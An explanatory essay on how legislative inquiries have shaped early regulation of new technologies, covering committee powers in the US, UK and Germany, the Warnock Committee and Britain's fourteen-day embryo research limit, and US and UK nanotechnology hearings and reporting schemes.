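# How legislative inquiries have shaped early regulation of emerging technologies

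## What a legislative inquiry is and how it can change a rule

A legislative inquiry is an investigation in which a committee of a parliament or congress takes evidence, usually in public. The committee chooses a subject, invites and questions people who know about it, and often publishes a report with recommendations. Some inquiries look into scandals or check how a ministry runs a programme. When the subject is a new technology, members mostly want to know whether and how the law should change, at a time when few of them understand the technology. Legislatures have held such inquiries on embryo research, nanotechnology, genetically modified crops, social media and automated vehicles, and since 2023 on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

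A committee conducting an inquiry can recommend a ban, a licence or a reporting duty, but it cannot make law, and the government or the full chamber can ignore its recommendations. The content of a statute that follows an inquiry may come from the committee, from a ministry that had already drafted it, or from companies that lobbied both. Telling these influences apart requires some knowledge of what committees can do.

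### The main forms

In the United States, a legislative inquiry may consist of one hearing or many. At each hearing, a committee questions witnesses. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, divides hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, which may not have been written yet. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy. Investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and their witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and on oath. Confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. The types overlap, and an investigation may lead to a bill. A committee does not have to base a bill on the testimony, or take up a bill at all after holding hearings. But the committee that hears the witnesses can usually also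 amend the bill and vote on it before the full chamber does, a step called markup.

Westminster separates those two jobs. The Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019) distinguishes select committees, whose members investigate a subject and report to their House, from the legislative committees that go through bills. The members who have spent a year on a technology are therefore often not the ones who amend the law on it. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a typical select committee inquiry opens with a public call for written evidence, then holds oral sessions, and ends with a report to which the government should reply within two months. Committees can depart from this process, and some inquiries end with only a letter or the published evidence. MPs set up the modern committees to watch government departments, but their range has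 widened. In a UK Parliament transcript, John Benger, then Clerk of the House of Commons and its senior adviser on procedure, agreed that committees may call private companies to account. He added that they often do so where people think there should be regulation and there is none, as is the case with most new technologies.

A joint committee on a draft bill draws its members from both Houses. After the government publishes the draft, the committee takes evidence on its clauses, and ministers then decide what to change before formally introducing the bill. One example is the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, whose chair, Damian Collins, appears as a witness in the Committee of Privileges' *Oral evidence* (2021). Witnesses before a joint committee can argue about the wording of a duty or the size of a fine, but they have less room to argue that the whole approach is mistaken,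 because the government chose that approach when it wrote the draft.

Germany's Enquete commission, in which members of the Bundestag sit with outside experts, has no close equivalent in the other two countries. Heyer and Liening's *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages* (2004) traces it to complaints in the 1960s that parliament drew its information from opinion polls and interest groups while ministries had advisory councils. The Bundestag wrote the commissions into its rules in June 1969, and a quarter of its members can force it to set one up. The experts vote on the report as equals and may write dissenting opinions, but only a member of parliament may chair. When Heyer and Liening wrote, recent commissions had 22 to 26 members, including 11 to 13 experts.

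The parties in parliament choose the commission's experts and tend to pick people whose views suit them. Heyer and Liening report that the experts still feel much less bound by the party line than the politicians do, but that the parties have mostly kept at least half the seats for politicians so that the experts cannot outvote them. When the Bundestag debates the finished report, the experts may only listen. The commission cannot introduce a bill, and because reports tend to arrive late in a parliamentary term, the next Bundestag often has to act on them.

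### What the powers can and cannot do

A committee's power to choose its question is easy to overlook. In Britain, a committee writes its own terms of reference, which state what an inquiry will examine, within the area its House has given it. These terms set the question the inquiry is to answer, and so which facts and objections count as relevant. The Commons tells people who submit evidence to include only what bears on the terms of reference, so an objection to the question itself has no natural place in the inquiry. For instance, the UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced in advance that the committee might ask whether safety testing before release should be legally mandatory. But a committee cannot make a government or a court adopt the same question.

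The choice of witnesses matters almost as much. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You collected data on 731,810 witness appearances at 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018. They treat testimony as the product of a committee's selective search, and they measured its "analytical information", meaning how much of it consisted of falsifiable statements about the policy. Officials and people from think tanks and research institutes supplied the highest proportions, and private citizens without an affiliation some of the lowest. Committees heard more from analytical witnesses at exploratory hearings than at hearings on a particular bill, where members already had a position to defend and used witnesses to build support for it. This favours early hearings on a new technology. But a falsifiable statement may still be false, and a company's engineer could score well while leaving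 out whatever would hurt the company.

Almost all Commons select committees can also send for "persons, papers and records", and US committees can issue subpoenas, but problems arise when somebody refuses. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* describes how Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, declined to appear before the Commons inquiry into "fake news". He ignored the committee's formal order and then an order from the House itself, the first of its kind in nearly a century. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019), the Committee of Privileges spent from May 2019 to May 2024 on an inquiry into how to enforce such orders, which led to no statute. The power also does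 not extend to ministers, because they sit in one House or the other. In July 2026 the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, complained in its *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026) that one committee had struggled to get regular sessions with the Home Secretary.

Congress has stronger powers to compel witnesses but still depends on others to enforce them. When someone defies a subpoena, the chamber can refer the case to federal prosecutors, who belong to the executive branch and may decline it. In 2021 the House referred two former aides of President Trump, Steve Bannon and Mark Meadows, for defying subpoenas from the committee investigating the Capitol attack. Prosecutors charged Bannon but not Meadows. In both countries most witnesses appear because refusing looks bad, and that pressure works better on well-known companies than on obscure ones.

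Publishing evidence is the easiest power for a committee to use. Evidence to a Commons committee carries parliamentary privilege, so nobody can use it as the basis of a lawsuit or prosecution against the witness. A former employee can therefore say things there that would be legally risky elsewhere. Once published, the evidence stays public. However, the House of Commons tells witnesses that committees typically do not publish commercially confidential material, which for a new technology may include the most important safety data. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt, but committees seldom have the staff to detect it.

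By custom, the British government replies to committee reports. Congress has no general counterpart to this custom, and its committees get their leverage from bills and budgets. British committees cannot dictate what a reply says, and sometimes it does not arrive on time. In March 2026, a minister said that 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 had received no response within the recommended time, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament in *House of Lords* (2026). The minister did not give the total number of reports, so the proportion is unknown.

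### Neighbouring bodies and hard cases

Several other bodies do similar work, and histories of technology regulation often confuse them with legislative inquiries. They differ from legislative inquiries in who sets the question and who has to respond to the findings.

| Body | Who sets the question | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative inquiry | A committee or its chamber | Legislators, in Germany sometimes with experts | A public record, usually a report to the chamber |
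| Committee of inquiry appointed by ministers | Ministers | Outsiders whom ministers choose | A report to ministers |
| Royal commission | The Crown, on ministers' advice | Appointed commissioners | A report to the Crown |
| Law commission review | A standing law-reform body, usually with ministers' agreement | Lawyers | A report, often with a draft bill |
| Regulator's consultation | The regulator | The regulator's staff | A decision or rule within existing powers |
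| Private briefing | Whoever convenes it | Invited speakers and legislators | Often no public record |

Legislative inquiries are weaker in some respects than some other kinds of inquiry. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, an inquiry that a minister sets up can compel evidence on pain of criminal penalties, which no select committee can do. But the minister writes the terms of reference and can end the inquiry early. The inquiry's recommendations are also no more certain to become law than a select committee's. In *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP*, two ministers, Campbell and Thomas-Symonds (2025), acknowledged that governments often accept public inquiries' recommendations and then fail to implement them.

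A body's name does not reliably show whether it is a legislative inquiry. A German "committee of inquiry" is a Bundestag body that investigates alleged misconduct, so it counts as one, while a British body with the same title may contain no legislators. New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification took a great deal of public evidence, but the government set it up. The Law Commissions, which reviewed automated vehicles in Britain, are not parliamentary bodies either. At the US Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, senators met with company heads, but the meetings were closed and held outside any committee, so they count as private briefings.

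The Warnock Committee, whose report underlies British law on embryo research, is the hardest case to classify. By the definition used here it was not a legislative inquiry, because ministers appointed it in 1982, wrote its remit and chose its members, including the philosopher Mary Warnock as chair. It reported in 1984, and Parliament debated the report for six years before passing a statute in 1990. Those debates were not a legislative inquiry either, since a debate takes no evidence from witnesses. Warnock still belongs in the comparison because it lacked everything particular to a parliamentary committee, including the power to summon witnesses. If such a body shaped the law more than most select committees have, then powers of compulsion explain less of an inquiry's influence than the quality of its question and the government's willingness to act on the answer.

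### Five routes from an inquiry to a rule

A committee can affect a rule by defining the question, putting facts on the record, supplying legal text, forcing a government to commit to a position, or amending a bill. One inquiry may do several of these. Each leaves different evidence, and for each a historian needs to rule out explanations that don't involve the committee's influence.

To show that a committee set the question under debate, a researcher needs documents from before the inquiry in which people were arguing about something else, or about several things at once. After the inquiry, ministers, opponents and newspapers should be using the committee's terms, and the main clause of the statute should answer the committee's question. Even then, the committee may have borrowed the question. If the same wording appears in a company's submission or an earlier ministry paper, the framing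 began there and the committee passed it on.

Facts that an inquiry puts on the record are good evidence that it shaped a rule if they were new and the people who wrote the rule used them. An example is a document that a company gave up only under threat of a summons and that a minister later cited when introducing the bill. A hearing that repeated what newspapers had already printed is weak evidence, however many people watched it. Thanks from politicians are also weak evidence. Ban and colleagues quote Senator Richard Blumenthal telling witnesses at a 2023 hearing on AI that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Altman runs OpenAI. The remark shows that the testimony and the proposals agreed, but only an earlier draft of the proposals could show that the testimony had changed them.

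An inquiry's influence is easiest to check when it works through legal text, because one can compare the committee's report with the statute. Shared ordinary phrases are weak evidence of influence, but an unusual definition, a particular number or an odd exception that appears in both is much stronger evidence, provided that no older document contains it. Joint committees on draft bills offer the clearest test, because dated texts exist from before and after the inquiry, and often a government paper explains each difference.

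A government can make a commitment in its reply to an inquiry or in what a minister tells a committee. The commitment can be credited to the inquiry if the government had previously refused or avoided the point and later kept its word. Phrases such as "accept in principle" or "keep under review" are not commitments. If the reply announces a bill that was already in preparation, that is little evidence of the inquiry's influence.

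In Congress, the members who hear the witnesses may also rewrite the bill, so a researcher can compare the text before and after markup and check whether any testimony dealt with the clause that changed. A British select committee has to rely on individual members to propose amendments in their own names, or on ministers to propose them. The evidence of the committee's influence is the amendment, the reasons its sponsor gave in debate, and the vote. A defeated amendment shows only that the committee had an opinion, unless the government later introduced a similar one.

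For any of these routes, a comparison with a country that had no inquiry can help show whether the inquiry changed the rule. If that country adopted a similar rule at about the same time, a shared cause, such as an accident, a trade agreement or a company's lobbying in both countries, is the more likely explanation.

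## How embryo research became a question about fourteen days

Framing, the choice of which question an inquiry will answer, can decide whose evidence matters. If a committee asks whether a human embryo is a person, a scientist who describes the diseases that embryo research might cure has little to offer, because nobody may kill one person to cure another. If it asks how long a licensed laboratory may keep an embryo alive, the scientist becomes a key witness, and a bishop who holds that life is sacred from conception can only object to the question. Between 1982 and 1990 British policy moved from the first question to the second. Much of this shift took place in the Warnock Committee, whose files opened to researchers in 2016, so historians can now follow it almost meeting by meeting.

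### The remit and the evidence

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer embryos to the womb. Scientists can study embryos that are not transferred, and in 1978 no British statute dealt with them.

Four years later ministers appointed Mary Warnock's committee. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, it was to consider developments in human fertilisation and embryology and "what policies and safeguards should be applied". The wording leaned slightly towards regulation, since safeguards are conditions on something that goes ahead. Warnock (1985) wrote in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that the members were obliged not to consider abortion. This helped the committee, because the anti-abortion movement was strong and saw IVF as part of the same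 fight. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister in 1982 and health secretary by 1990, told the Commons that there had been no wide public controversy about embryos when the committee started work (Hansard, 1990).

Nearly 300 organisations and specialists submitted evidence, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) studied the 97 organisational submissions that addressed embryo research, and counted 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 unclear. Besides churches, the opponents included Southampton University's law faculty, which wanted a legal ban, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which called the experiments unethical, partly because an embryo cannot consent. Supporters mostly wrote about infertility and inherited disease and said much less than the opponents about the embryo's moral status. Many of them wanted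 a time limit. Two Scottish medical bodies suggested 21 days, while the Maternity Alliance backed 14, a figure it took from guidelines by the Medical Research Council, the main public funder of medical research.

Only one submission, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, clearly stated the view that the committee's majority later adopted. The rabbis held that an embryo's value grows as it develops, so research could be justified at the earliest stage.

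The letters were far more hostile. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) describes a table, prepared by the committee's civil servants in November 1983, that listed eight letters in support of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos. People with strong views are the most likely to write, so the table is weak evidence of what the general public thought. Still, neither the letters nor the submissions show a majority for what the committee recommended. Hammond-Browning could not establish how the members weighed the evidence. The government never published it, and the House of Commons Library had mislaid most of it by 2014.

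### From persons to licences

Warnock, a philosopher, thought that several of the questions people brought to the committee were badly put. Many witnesses and some members began by asking when life begins. She replied that eggs and sperm are also alive and human, and that nothing follows from this about how to treat them. The embryo had no rights in law, so asking whether it had rights meant asking about moral rights, and therefore about how people ought to treat it. Warnock also thought that no set of criteria could settle whether the embryo is a person in the way that criteria can settle whether a bird is a yellow wagtail or a grey one. Following John Locke, she took "person" to be a legal term for those whom people have decided to treat as persons. In her view all these questions came back to how society ought to treat a human embryo, so she had the committee ask that instead.

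In practice the question became narrower still. Franklin describes Paper 57, a list of "key questions" that the committee's civil servants circulated in October 1983. The civil servants recorded the members' agreement that the start of life was "a matter of belief as much as science", and that the central issue was the embryo's moral status and how much protection it should have. But the eleven points for decision did not include moral status. They covered whether scientists could make embryos for research, whose consent they would need, who would approve experiments, and whether a new statutory body should issue licences. They also included possible cut-offs: five to six days, when the embryo starts to implant in the womb; eleven to twelve, when it finishes; or fourteen. A member could still answer that no research should take place, but most of the other points mattered only if some research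 did.

The civil servants also supplied papers on how Britain controlled animal experiments, genetic manipulation and dangerous pathogens. After the November meeting, the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, told the Home Office that members had in mind a licensing system parallel to the one proposed for animal experiments.

Croft's notes also show why there would be a cut-off at all. In an internal memo after the October meeting, she wrote that Warnock had privately said she saw no objection to experiments at any stage. But Warnock accepted that public feeling required controls and probably a limit. The chair therefore wanted a limit before the committee had found a biological reason for one.

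### The primitive streak and the calendar

The members found it difficult to justify a particular limit. Supporters of research tended to suggest limits that matched how long they could keep an embryo alive, and the civil servants warned in Paper 57 that a technical breakthrough could overturn any such limit. The members therefore needed a limit based on a change in the embryo itself.

The civil servants prepared Paper 59 for the meeting of 9 November 1983. Its two-page annex showed the stages of development in twelve drawings, from fertilisation to the embryonic disc, a small plate of cells that forms as the embryo implants. The annex explained that most cells of the early embryo become the placenta and membranes, and that the fetus grows only from cells in the disc. The civil servants called this part "the embryo proper". Members had earlier agreed to use "embryo" for everything from fertilisation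 to the eighth week. Paper 59 gave them a second, narrower meaning, under which no embryo existed in the first days after fertilisation.

Franklin thinks this account very probably came from Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist and the committee's senior scientist. The evidence is indirect because McLaren's discussion paper, "Where to Draw the Line?", is missing from the files. But Croft told Warnock that McLaren's paper contained most of the substance on the limit, and in 1984 McLaren published an article with the same title and a very similar argument.

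Fifteen of the sixteen members attended the November meeting and spent the whole day on embryo experiments. Croft had expected sharp disagreement but reported the most constructive meeting so far. The members reached a view on research on every type of embryo except those that scientists might make specially for research, but they did not choose a number of days.

In December some members proposed a fourteen-day limit, which they believed the scientific community widely regarded as reasonable. At about fourteen days the embryo has finished implanting and the primitive streak begins to form, a thickening in the embryonic disc that is the first visible sign of the body's axis. In BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology*, Warnock recalled learning from McLaren that the streak becomes the beginnings of the spinal cord. Until it appears, nobody can tell whether the disc will produce one individual,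 twins or none. Croft, whom Franklin interviewed in 2008, thought this point about individuality had persuaded most of the committee.

The Medical Research Council had proposed a fourteen-day limit before the committee did, and a US government advisory board had endorsed the same limit in 1979. The committee added a public justification for the limit and recommended making it a criminal offence to exceed it.

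The members also wanted the limit set in days, which could be counted on a calendar, rather than by the streak itself. Warnock told Franklin that a developmental point would have been "disputable", since another scientist might find a more important one or claim that a particular embryo was developing late.

The committee reported in July 1984, and seven of its sixteen members dissented on research. Three opposed all research that would prevent an embryo from implanting, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but objected to making embryos for research. The majority of nine would have allowed both under licence. No member objected to giving the embryo some protection in law.

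### The argument for the limit

Warnock's article and the committee's papers together give an argument with six steps:

1. Research on human embryos has brought great benefits and will probably bring more, and tests on animals cannot fully replace it.
2. The research destroys the embryo. This is a harm even if the embryo feels nothing, so the research is acceptable only while the embryo lacks the value of a child.
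3. In the first days most of the embryo's cells will not become part of a fetus, and it may still turn into twins or nothing. Its connection to any future baby is remote.
4. This changes at around fourteen days, when the primitive streak appears.
5. Embryos develop at different speeds and biologists can dispute which stage matters, so the law should count days.
6. People who disagree about the morality still need one law, and they will consent to research only within a limit that the state enforces.

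The argument for the fourteen-day limit is weakest where it moves from biological facts to moral value. Warnock conceded that the judgement was intuitive and perhaps sentimental. She rejected pain as the test because it would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate.

Both opponents and supporters of embryo research criticised this move. The three members who opposed all research argued that an embryo of any age has the potential to become a person. Warnock answered that an unfertilised egg can also become a person under the right conditions, and that nobody thinks there is a duty to provide them. The dissenters replied that researchers create embryos on purpose and then destroy them. The philosopher John Harris, who supports embryo research, thought the streak irrelevant. He argued, as Hammond-Browning reports, that if potential matters,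 it is there before the streak as much as afterwards, and the streak only makes clear how many human beings might result. His argument counts against a fourteen-day limit whether one wants no research or more of it.

Another objection is that the committee "by-passed" the embryo's status instead of resolving it, as the ethicist David Jones wrote in a 2011 article quoted by BioNews, a newsletter on fertility and genetics. He argued that how one should treat a being depends on what it is, so the committee could not properly decide how to treat the embryo before settling its status. Warnock herself came to regret part of the report's language, telling the Lords in 2002 that "respect for the embryo" had been a foolish expression, since nobody can respectfully pour something down the sink.

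Jones is right that the question of the embryo's status remained. The claim that an embryo did not count before fourteen days is itself a contested answer to that question. By calling the old questions unhelpful, the committee gave that answer without having to defend it at length.

The best defence of the committee is that a settlement needed a clear limit more than an agreed theory of the embryo's moral status. Hammond-Browning doubts that the report would have appeared if the committee had had to define that status. Its members disagreed, the evidence conflicted, and a ruling that full status begins at fertilisation would have threatened the Abortion Act of 1967. Warnock hoped for something that everyone would consent to, whatever their private reservations. I find this a persuasive reason for having a limit, but it does not show that the limit should be fourteen days, because a ban from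 fertilisation would have been just as clear and easier to police. Only the claims about the benefits of research and the early embryo's lower value support fourteen days over a ban.

### Six years in Parliament

Parliament's first response was hostile. Hansard's *Human Embryos* (1985) records that on 15 February 1985 MPs presented petitions against embryo research, one of which had gathered 2 million signatures in under two months. The member presenting it called this the largest number since the Chartist petitions for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s. The petitioners called the newly fertilised embryo "a real, living individual human being". They also quoted the Warnock report's statement that the embryo's status was a matter of fundamental principle, but reached the opposite conclusion to the report's.

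Enoch Powell then introduced his Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have allowed doctors to create or keep an embryo outside the body only to enable a particular woman to have a child. Powell, the report's leading opponent in Parliament, also set aside the question of when a human being begins, which he called unanswerable. He did not argue that the embryo was a person, but rested his case on a widely shared repugnance that he would have expected even atheists to feel. MPs backed the bill by 238 votes to 66, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time.

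Supporters of research used the reprieve to organise. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which held laboratories to the fourteen-day limit before any law required it. Scientists, doctors, patients and sympathetic MPs founded a campaign group called Progress. Franklin describes Warnock and McLaren, who had helped draw the limit, as lobbying for it almost constantly between 1984 and 1990.

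Many scientists called the embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo", and critics accused them of renaming it to make the research sound harmless. The idea went back to Paper 57, where the civil servants had referred to a "pre-embryonic period". But according to a BioNews account of a talk she gave decades later, Warnock said the committee had dropped the notion because it could imply that the early embryo was insignificant or did not exist. The scientists lost the argument, and the 1990 Act uses "embryo" throughout. Before it passed, ministers extended its controls to eggs still being fertilised.

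The government consulted again in 1986 and promised in a 1987 white paper to let Parliament decide whether to allow embryo research. When the bill reached the Lords in November 1989, clause 11 came in two versions, one permitting research under licence and the other prohibiting it. Peers chose to permit it and rejected an amendment that would have limited research to embryos left over from fertility treatment. Ministers then gave the Commons the same choice, and party managers allowed a free vote. Clarke backed research but said he did so as an individual MP. He also reminded members that if the whole bill fell, research would remain legal, with each scientist deciding when to stop. On 23 April 1990 the Commons voted for research by 364 to 193.

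Hammond-Browning, who draws on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the change since 1985 to the scientists' united front and growing divisions among religious opponents. The case for research also changed, with genetic disease moving from a minor theme in the early debates to the central one in many later speeches. Days before the Commons vote, a team in London reported the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos, which gave members a concrete result to set against the moral objection. Time probably helped too. Warnock later said the six years had let the public get used to the idea.

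Fewer MPs changed their minds between the two votes than the totals suggest. Only 304 voted on Powell's bill, on a Friday, when many members are in their constituencies. By 1990, after a general election, votes against research had fallen by 45 and votes in favour had risen by 298. Much of that gain must have come from members who had not voted in 1985, so the campaign may have done as much to bring supporters to the vote as to convert opponents.

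### The limit after 1990

The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses both treatment and research. Research must stop at fourteen days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* trace the 1990 Act's provisions to the Warnock report.

At first the HFEA could license research for five purposes, mostly related to infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited conditions. After scientists isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, researchers hoped to use them against other diseases, and regulations in 2001 added three purposes: understanding how embryos develop, understanding serious disease, and developing treatments for it. Peers approved the regulations with a promise that a select committee would study the subject. The Lords committee on stem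 cell research, under Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, reported in February 2002 and supported both the regulations and the fourteen-day limit. By then the regulations had been in effect for a year, but the promise of an inquiry had made them easier to pass.

A Commons committee had more influence over hybrid embryos, which combine human and animal material. In 2005 the Science and Technology Committee recommended allowing them for research up to fourteen days, in a report that nearly half its members disowned. Ministers instead proposed a general ban in December 2006, while two research teams were seeking permission to put human genetic material into animal eggs. The committee held a new inquiry and in 2007 recommended licensing. The draft bill that ministers published the following month allowed several kinds of hybrid under licence. The 2008 Act went further, and applied the fourteen-day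 limit to hybrids too. The timing is consistent with the inquiry having had an effect, but scientists and medical charities were pressing for the same change, so the committee deserves only part of the credit.

For its first 25 years the fourteen-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. In 2016 scientists reported growing embryos for up to thirteen days. Warnock, by then in her nineties, thought it too soon to extend the limit and feared a backlash. By 2026, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*, laboratories were destroying embryos at fourteen days because the law required it, no longer because the technique failed.

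In November 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit, so that researchers could apply case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, proposed a legal maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists study how the neural tube closes and early organs form. Each project going past fourteen days would have its own limit set in its licence. Neither proposal has become law, and only Parliament can change the limit.

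Croft had anticipated this difficulty. She told Franklin that fourteen days was not intellectually justifiable in the long run, and that a limit tied to technique would collapse once "some clever person" kept embryos alive for 21 days. Tying the limit to the primitive streak was supposed to prevent that, yet the case for moving it now rests on what scientists could learn from embryos after the streak has formed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor suggested that the rule may only ever have been a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept. She added that the benefits were speculative and were promised by the scientists who stood to gain most. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replied in effect that the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists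 can only do this research by studying the days when those problems arise.

### The American question about money

In the United States, the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the federal health department, had already found in 1979 that research on embryos up to fourteen days could be ethically acceptable. Federal rules required the board's review before the government could fund IVF research, but the department let the board lapse in 1980, so no project could qualify. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993. The next year, a panel advising the National Institutes of Health recommended funding some embryo research.

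In 1996, Congress barred the federal health department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys them. The ban was a rider to the department's funding law, known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment after its sponsors, Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. Congress has renewed it each year.

The amendment made the debate about whether taxpayers should fund embryo research. That suited opponents, who could win a vote on spending without having to pass a criminal law, but it did not restrict privately funded work. Federal law requires no licence and sets no time limit for such work, and the states differ widely: some ban embryo research, while California has funded work on embryonic stem cells. Elsewhere, scientists have followed the fourteen-day limit as a professional guideline, which the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed in 2021. Growing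 a human embryo for a fifteenth day is a crime in Britain, but not for a privately funded scientist in an American state with no law on the matter.

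## Nanotechnology and the problem of inquiring early

When the Warnock Committee started work, doctors had been delivering IVF babies for four years. Legislators turned to nanotechnology earlier in its development, before most of its products existed. Nanotechnology means working with matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Materials can behave differently at the nanoscale. Lord Krebs, who chaired a Lords inquiry into nanotechnology in food, told peers that silver normally melts at 960 degrees Celsius but that a hairdryer can melt silver nanoparticles (Hansard, *Nanotechnologies and Food*, 2010). Manufacturers want these new properties, but the same properties might make a familiar substance harmful.

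### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of regulating at such a moment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, firms have built factories, customers depend on the products, and change is slow and expensive. The argument has four premises:

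1. Nobody can predict a technology's important effects until many people use it.
2. Once many people use it, it is hard to change.
3. Governments have real power over it in its early years.
4. There is no period in between when governments know enough and can still act cheaply.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A committee that inquires early can also pay for research or make firms disclose what they know. The nanotechnology inquiries tried mostly to increase knowledge and left most decisions about limits to regulators.

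### Two hearings in Washington

On 22 June 1999 a House subcommittee heard four witnesses on nanotechnology, and all four wanted the federal government to fund it. According to the American Institute of Physics report *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), one was an official of the National Science Foundation, which funded such research and wanted a larger budget for it. Another was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who said that a private investor would be "a fool" to start a company at that stage, because a product might take 10 or 20 years. The chairman, Nick Smith, concluded that everyone who had heard the testimony would be "flag bearers" for the field. But the White House had named nanotechnology a research priority a month earlier, so the hearing supported a plan that was already under way. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National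 Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field.

By 2003 nanotechnology had also raised fears. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had warned in 2000 of self-copying robots too small to see, and Michael Crichton had published a novel about swarms of them. The House Science Committee was preparing a bill to write the initiative into law, and on 9 April 2003 it held a hearing on nanotechnology's social effects. The hearing charter, in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), listed three questions: what concerns people had, how anyone could anticipate a technology's consequences, and how to build research and debate on these concerns into federal programmes. None was about whether the government should restrict anything, and the committee invited no regulator.

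The charter also described an early attempt to study the social effects of nanotechnology. The National Academy of Sciences had found that in 2001 the National Science Foundation invited research proposals on the subject, received few and funded none. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the money, and the panels that judged the proposals for research centres included no social scientists.

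The four witnesses included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that continuing research was a moral imperative because technology had relieved so much suffering and a great deal remained. Christine Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, which had written guidelines for the responsible development of advanced nanotechnology. The political scientist Langdon Winner warned that people with doubts about a technology speak later and more hesitantly than its promoters. He also preferred technologies with reversible consequences, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

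Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, directed a centre that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. She warned that enthusiasm could turn to revulsion, as it had with genetically modified food, and that ignorance of the long-term harms "could cripple the field", as quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Members of both parties used the same comparison. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, said researchers could not again tell the public, "Trust us. It is safe." Smith, a Republican, wanted research partly to weaken groups that were calling for a moratorium. Both therefore had a reason to fund safety studies whether or not they intended to regulate, because the public might otherwise reject the products.

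One witness, Winner, changed the text of the bill. He had proposed panels of ordinary citizens to discuss the ethics of nanotechnology, and a month later he reported with surprise that the bill the House had just passed included them (Talbott and Winner, 2003). The final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003, kept the panels as one way to hold public discussions, "as appropriate". The Act also listed the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to consider. That phrase is not in the committee's summary of the original bill, and Kurzweil had written two books on intelligent machines, so it may have come from the hearing, though a member of Congress could also have thought of it independently.

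The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. It required a coordination office, an advisory panel, outside reviews every three years, and research on ethical, environmental and social concerns. It did not require companies to test, report or label materials, or to wait for permission to sell them, though older laws on chemicals, drugs and food still applied. Two days after the president signed the Act, the House Science Committee held a hearing in Texas on jobs, published as *Nanotechnology Research and Development: The Biggest Little Thing in Texas* (2003).

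### Asking firms to report

The Commons Science and Technology Committee also looked first at funding, and its April 2004 report, *Too little too late?*, criticised the government for investing too little in nanotechnology. Ministers had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's leading scientific and engineering academies, to consider safety. In July 2004 the academies recommended that chemicals law treat nanoparticles as new substances, and that the research councils set up a centre to study their toxicity. Ministers did not adopt the proposal for a centre, and left toxicity research mainly to scientists who chose to apply for grants.

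Ministers turned to a voluntary reporting scheme to find out which materials firms were making. The environment department, Defra, consulted on it in 2006. Defra (2009) counted 37 replies, including 15 from industry and trade associations and 8 from civil society organisations. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) warned that such a scheme could supplement research into the risks but could not replace it.

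DEFRA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme ran for two years from September 2006. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, noted that it had received nine submissions by May 2008, none of them in the latest quarter. The final total was eleven, nine from industry and two from academia, according to the ethics blog CSEP Library (2009).

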